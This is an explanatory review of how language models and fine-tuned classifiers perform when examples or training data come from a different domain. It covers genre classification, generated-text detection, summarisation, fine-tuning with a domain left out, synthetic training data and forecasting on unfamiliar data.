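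There are two reasons to hope that large pretrained language models close the gap. A model pretrained on most kinds of text should encounter few of the unknown words that hurt a tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal. Prompting also needs no labelled training set from which the model could learn patterns specific to a single genre. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) makes the second point when it compares GPT-5 and other prompted models with fine-tuned classifiers, which need large amounts of labelled text. Calderon and colleagues' finding that few-shot models often beat fine-tuned ones on text from another domain also supports this hope.

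The argument is strongest for unfamiliar words and constructions and weaker for concept shift, because pretraining on more text doesn't teach a model whether a particular company counts refund requests as complaints. Developers who want a model to follow their own rules usually add examples to the prompt or fine-tune it, and both reintroduce labelled text from a particular domain.

### Examples from the wrong topic

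Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, tested whether a few examples from one domain are enough to make a model perform worse on others. They used a corpus of six genres, including news, reviews and personal writing, and treated each of 25 topics, such as sport or history, as a domain.

1. They scored every text for how strongly it was about each topic.
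2. For each topic, they picked two genres at random and ten test texts that were strongly about the topic, five from each genre.
3. They gave the model a prompt with five-shot examples of the two genres. The examples came either from other texts on the same topic or from texts that had least to do with it.
4. They asked the model to sort the test texts into the two genres.

They repeated the experiment with human-written and machine-written text as the two classes. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the machine versions on the same topics and in the same style as the human texts. Unlike the trained detectors described earlier, the prompted models had only the examples to learn from. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50%.

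| Task and model | Examples on the same topic | Examples on other topics | Other topics, with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre: GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
| Genre: Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Genre: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 82.0 |
| Genre: Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.6 | 64.4 | 66.0 |
| Genre: GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 63.2 |
| Detection: GPT-4o | 82.8 | 65.2 | 85.2 |
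| Detection: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.6 | 73.2 | 82.0 |
| Detection: Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.2 | 68.4 | 76.4 |

GPT-4o lost 21.6 points on genre and 17.6 on detection. The test texts were the same in both conditions and only the examples changed, so these losses are target drops and cannot be due to harder text. Each score is based on 250 test texts, so its margin of error is about four to six points, well below GPT-4o's losses.

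With examples from other topics, GPT-4o scored only three or four points higher than BERT, a model from 2018. Roussinov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the same few examples, and it scored 64.4% on genre and 62.0% on detection.

The researchers then tried to fix the problem with instructions. Telling GPT-4o to classify by genre, or to ignore the topic when detecting machine-written text, raised its scores by only one to three points. The detailed instructions in the last column helped more, recovering a third of GPT-4o's loss on genre and, by the researchers' measure, all of its loss on detection. They listed features the model should use, such as tone, sentence structure and purpose, and required its criteria to apply to texts on any topic.

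However, Roussinov and colleagues did not test the detailed instructions with same-topic examples. The instructions might have raised those scores too, leaving some of the gap. GPT-4o's detection score of 85.2% with the instructions is higher than its score with same-topic examples and the basic prompt, so the instructions probably helped the model with detection in general, as well as stopping it from relying on topic.

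The prompts also did not describe the classes, so that the model would have to work out the task from the examples. Most developers would ask the model whether a text is a news report or a review. The drops are therefore a better guide to prompts that define the task through examples than to ordinary prompts. The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6.

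### How correct examples can mislead

Suppose the examples in a prompt are album reviews, labeled as the first class, and news reports about share prices, labeled as the second. The rules "texts about music belong to the first class" and "reviews belong to the first class" fit these examples equally well, but they give different answers for a news report about a concert. If all the reviews and news reports had been about music, the first rule would not have fit them.

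More examples help only if they separate the right rule from the wrong one. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove under certain assumptions that examples can outweigh an instruction unlike any in the pretraining data. The instruction has a fixed effect, while the evidence from examples grows with their number. In a simplified version of the argument, the odds that the model settles on the right task after $N$ examples are

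$$\text{odds} = c\,e^{dN},$$

where $c$ depends on the instruction and $d$ is the average evidence per example. If a strange instruction makes $c$ equal to 1/20 and $d$ is 1, three examples bring the odds back to even and six raise them to about 20 to 1. But if every example fits both rules, $d$ is 0 and the odds never improve, however many examples the prompt contains.

Even correct examples can lower a model's accuracy. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that accuracy fell substantially across several tasks, model families and model sizes when examples were altered in ways that kept their answers right.

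Examples from another domain can also help. *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (2026) found that problems in mathematics and logic share patterns of reasoning, such as combining several branches of an argument. Models often miss these patterns without examples, but a well-chosen example from the other field can lead models to use them. The example needs to share the structure that the new problem requires, which is hard to judge by hand.

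### Summarisers trained on news

Fine-tuning should tie a model to its source more closely than prompting does. DeLucia and Dredze (2025), in *Can one size fit all?*, tested this on multi-document summarisation (condensing several texts into one summary) with news stories, scientific papers and Reddit conversations.

Three of their four systems were fine-tuned models of about 336 million parameters, tiny by the standards of late 2026. The fourth was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, which they prompted with one example instead of fine-tuning. The next table shows the four systems' average results when the training text or example was news and the test text was not.

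| Measure | What it compares | Score on news | Change on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Single words shared with a human summary | 0.43 | −51% |
| ROUGE-L | Words shared in the same order | 0.22 | −41% |
| MoverScore | Meanings of the words in the two summaries | 0.20 | −92% |
| Relevance | The two summaries as wholes | 0.78 | +2% |
| Consistency | The summary's facts and those in the sources | 0.72 | −7% |

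News was the worst training domain on the first three measures. These measures fell by 9% to 31% for conversation and changed by −7% to +6% for science.

The changes are relative, so they depend heavily on the starting score. MoverScore runs from −1 to 1, and a fall of 92% takes it from 0.20 to about 0.02. This drop is less severe than it looks, because systems trained and tested on conversation scored only 0.07, and those trained and tested on science only 0.03.

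The fall in ROUGE-1 can be split roughly into a target drop and an in-domain difference. The score fell 51%, from 0.43 to about 0.21, while systems trained on the other two domains averaged 0.27 on their own text. So about 0.06 of the 0.22 lost is target drop. The other 0.16 is in-domain difference, which arises because human summaries of conversations and papers are harder to match word for word. This split is approximate because it uses averages over different systems, but it suggests that training on news did much less damage than the headline percentages imply.

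Differences in style explain much of the remaining gap. In one example, the news-trained summariser pulled quotations out of a Reddit thread and the science-trained one inserted citations, while the human summary did neither. A summary can contain the right information and still share few words with the reference, which is probably why relevance barely changed.

But the relevance and consistency scores come from a model that was itself trained on altered news articles. It gave human-written science summaries an average coherence score of 0.43, compared with 0.80 for human-written news summaries. DeLucia and Dredze conclude that the scoring model may penalise text unlike its training data. A fall in its scores can therefore come from the summariser, the scoring model or both.

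Llama 3.1 8B's scores hardly changed when its one example came from another domain. Its relevance fell by 1% and its ROUGE-1 rose by 7%, while the three fine-tuned systems lost 19% to 32% on ROUGE-1. PRIMERA, the best of those three, had a higher ROUGE-1 than Llama when the domains matched (0.35 against 0.29) but a slightly lower one on other domains (about 0.28 against 0.31).

This result is compatible with GPT-4o's large losses because the two models depended on their examples to different degrees. The instruction to write a summary was enough for Llama, which scored about as well with no example, so a poor example could do little harm. In the genre experiment, the examples were GPT-4o's main source of information about the task. Prompted models therefore look most robust when an instruction can define the task without examples.

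### Leaving one domain out of fine-tuning

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *OVERLAP, UNIQUE AND CONFLICT*, directly measured how much performance drops when a domain is missing from the training data. In their task, a model receives two accounts of the same thing and must list the statements on which they agree, those on which they conflict, and those that appear in only one. The data consists of about 22,600 pairs of texts from factual news, political news and peer reviews of scientific papers.

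They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, on all three domains, then again with each domain left out. Leaving out a news domain lowered F1 on that domain by only 0.2 to 1.9 points, compared with 4.8 to 6.7 points for peer reviews.

The small losses on news are not strong evidence of broad transfer, because the other news domain was still in the training data. About a third of the political pairs that Hossain and Karmaker gathered came from the same collection as the factual ones. Peer reviews are the only domain in the study that no other domain closely resembles.

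Leaving out the peer reviews also removed 45% of the training pairs, but the smaller training set explains only part of the loss. In a separate test, training Qwen3-8B on a random quarter of the data lowered its scores on agreements and conflicts by only about two to three points.

The losses look smaller when compared with the gains from training on news. This table gives F1 scores on peer reviews, with the untuned models given only instructions.

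| Statements to find | Qwen3-8B, untuned | Qwen3-8B, tuned on news only | Qwen3-8B, tuned on all three | Gemma 4 31B, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 39.3 | 53.0 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Conflicts | 18.9 | 46.3 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| Only in the first text | 57.1 | 70.2 | 75.5 | 71.7 |
| Only in the second text | 53.7 | 70.2 | 75.6 | 69.9 |

Training on news alone gave between two thirds and 85% of the improvement from training on all three domains, so fine-tuning on a different domain was far better than no fine-tuning. Some of that benefit may come from learning the labelling conventions, since the same language models labelled all three domains by the same procedure. The improvement might have been smaller on a new domain with its own annotators and guidelines.

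Gemma 4 31B, an open model from 2026, has about four times as many parameters as the news-tuned Qwen model. Without any fine-tuning, it did at least as well as that model on three of the four kinds of statement and nearly as well on the fourth. This only partly supports the hopeful argument. At finding agreements, Gemma was level with the Qwen model tuned on all three domains. On conflicts, it made up less than half of the loss from tuning without peer reviews, and on statements found in only one text it made up little or none. Gemma's F1 for statements found in only one text was also lower on peer reviews (70 to 72) than on the two kinds of news (78 to 83). The study does not show whether unfamiliarity or difficulty caused that gap.

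### Generated training data

If no labelled corpus covers every domain, developers could ask a language model to write one. Chouhan and Perry (2026) tried this in *Verdict* for routine office decisions, such as whether an email needs a reply or how serious a security alert is. They wanted a small model that could read and answer the questions for a kind of work it had never seen.

1. Claude Sonnet 5 designed 96 workflows in 24 domains, including insurance, logistics and law. Each workflow had six to nine hidden factors and five questions with written options.
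2. The researchers sampled values for the factors, and another language model wrote a realistic case to match.
3. Three further models each gave a probability for every answer, and the average became the label.

The resulting corpus had 9,277 decisions. Chouhan and Perry trained small models of up to 395 million parameters on it, then tested them on a benchmark with four other workflows. The models were right on 25% to 34% of decisions. A baseline that used only the frequency of each answer scored 47%.

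Much of the failure arose because Chouhan and Perry sampled the factors uniformly, which made severe combinations far too common. Suppose a security alert has six possible warning signs, and each appears independently in 10% of real alerts. Only 1.6% of real alerts would have three or more. If a generator includes each sign half of the time, 66% of its alerts would. A model trained on those alerts will predict serious trouble almost everywhere. Their models did overpredict severity, and they gave the benchmark's most common answers too rarely.

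This is label shift, and it makes the comparison with the baseline harsher on the trained models than it looks, because the baseline uses the frequency of each answer in the benchmark, which the models had no way to learn. Choosing at random would have scored about 31%, so two of the three models trained on the corpus did slightly better than chance and one did worse.

The models were right on only 42% to 53% of decisions in generated workflows held out from training, so class balance was not the only problem. Chouhan and Perry conclude that a general model would need many more kinds of workflow and more realistic cases. Poor labels are a less likely cause, because a 32-billion-parameter language model given the same labelling prompt matched 70% of the benchmark's answers.

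Generated data has worked better for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text follows from another. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) generated 685,000 examples, deliberately varying their domain and length. T5-small, an old and very small model, did about 7% better on average on unfamiliar test sets when trained on these examples than when trained on the best existing dataset. The gain was smaller for T5 XXL, the largest model in the same family.

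Their corpus was more than 70 times as large as Chouhan and Perry's. It also covered a single task whose labels mean the same thing in every domain, whereas each office workflow had its own questions and answers. Either difference could explain the better result.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) used data generated from altered versions of public documents, and the task was to answer questions from material supplied in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 17.5% to 32.9% on questions about fictional material and from 9.0% to 14.1% on questions about public documents. The larger gain on fictional material suggests that the model had become better at using the text in the prompt, a skill that should carry over to new domains.

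Generated examples can also inherit the domain of the text they are made from. *TrueTeacher* (2023) re-examined several methods of generating training data for programs that check summaries against their sources. When the generated examples all came from one news collection, CNN/Daily Mail, most of the programs did well on that collection and much worse on another, XSum. One of them did worse on XSum than a program trained without generated data.

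A more targeted approach is to generate text only for the combinations of genre and topic that the training corpus lacks. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023) did this in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, and it improved a genre classifier's F1 by up to 50% on some topics and hardly at all on others. Developers who try it still need real labelled text from the new topic to find out how much it helped.

### What counts as a new domain for a pretrained model

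These experiments all have a labelled source domain, even if it is only five examples. When a model is prompted without examples, the nearest equivalent is its pretraining text, and the developers of most leading models do not say exactly what that text contained. Outsiders therefore can't tell which test sets are in-domain, so they can't calculate a source drop. A score of 85% on legal contracts could mean that the model performs well on unfamiliar text, or that its pretraining text included a million contracts.

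To keep answers out of the training data, researchers often test models on material created after the models were trained, as in some of the contests that Sculley and colleagues describe. But new material can still come from a familiar domain. Tomorrow's newspaper will contain new stories, but their style will be common in the training data. A factory's ten-year-old maintenance notes may be far less similar to that data.

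The best evidence for this distinction comes from forecasting time series, such as hourly temperatures, rather than from text. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared 13 forecasting methods, six of which were models pretrained on large collections of time series. All the test data came from 2026, after the release of every pretrained model, so none of them could have memorised it.

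The pretrained models won clearly on five of seven groups of series. On electricity data, an old statistical method ranked first, and on exchange rates no method was distinguishable from a naive forecast. The largest gain was on weekly counts of visits to Wikipedia pages, where the error was 28% lower than that of the best classical method. Such counts made up most of the pretraining data for TimesFM, one of the models.

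Wikipedia traffic might suit pretrained models, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared these models with each other. Among the six pretrained models, the TimesFM versions ranked on average 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos versions on Wikipedia traffic, but only 0.09 places ahead on the other domains. Both families were tested on the same series, so the difficulty of the series cannot easily explain the larger lead on Wikipedia traffic.

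The effect is small, and the evidence for it comes from one domain and one corpus whose contents are public. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe it as an association, and TimesFM could suit Wikipedia traffic for some other reason. Still, it is a reason to doubt that testing on recent data alone can show how a model handles an unfamiliar domain. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend holding out whole domains and stating which ones a model's pretraining data contained, which depends on developers disclosing more than they do now.

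### Evidence on the newest models

Few published studies test how well the leading models of late 2026 transfer from one domain to another. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, among others, on identifying who or what wrote a text. High accuracy would show that a model can recognise style, but not how much accuracy it loses when its examples come from a different domain from the texts it is tested on.

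Scores for separate genres are easier to find, but they don't show why the scores differ. *AuthBench* (2026) tests how well models match texts by the same author. In that test, E5-Mistral, an older model with 7 billion parameters, had a correct match among its top five candidates for 73% of research texts, 26% of news texts and 5% of media texts. Research texts may be more familiar to the model, or their authors may be easier to tell apart.

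The older results do not show a consistent trend to extrapolate either. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, genre accuracy rose by 19.2 points with examples on the same topic but by only 8.0 with examples on other topics, so the gap doubled. Between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose by 8.8 points with same-topic examples and 11.2 with other-topic examples, so the gap shrank. GPT-6 Astra could be almost unaffected by the topic of its examples, or it could have become better at picking up any pattern in them, including misleading ones.

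Repeating the experiment on current models would be cheap, since the original cost about $200 in fees. Two additions would make it more informative. Testing a prompt that names the genres but gives no examples would show whether developers can avoid the problem by describing the task in words. Testing the detailed instructions together with examples on the same topic would show how much of the gap the instructions really close.
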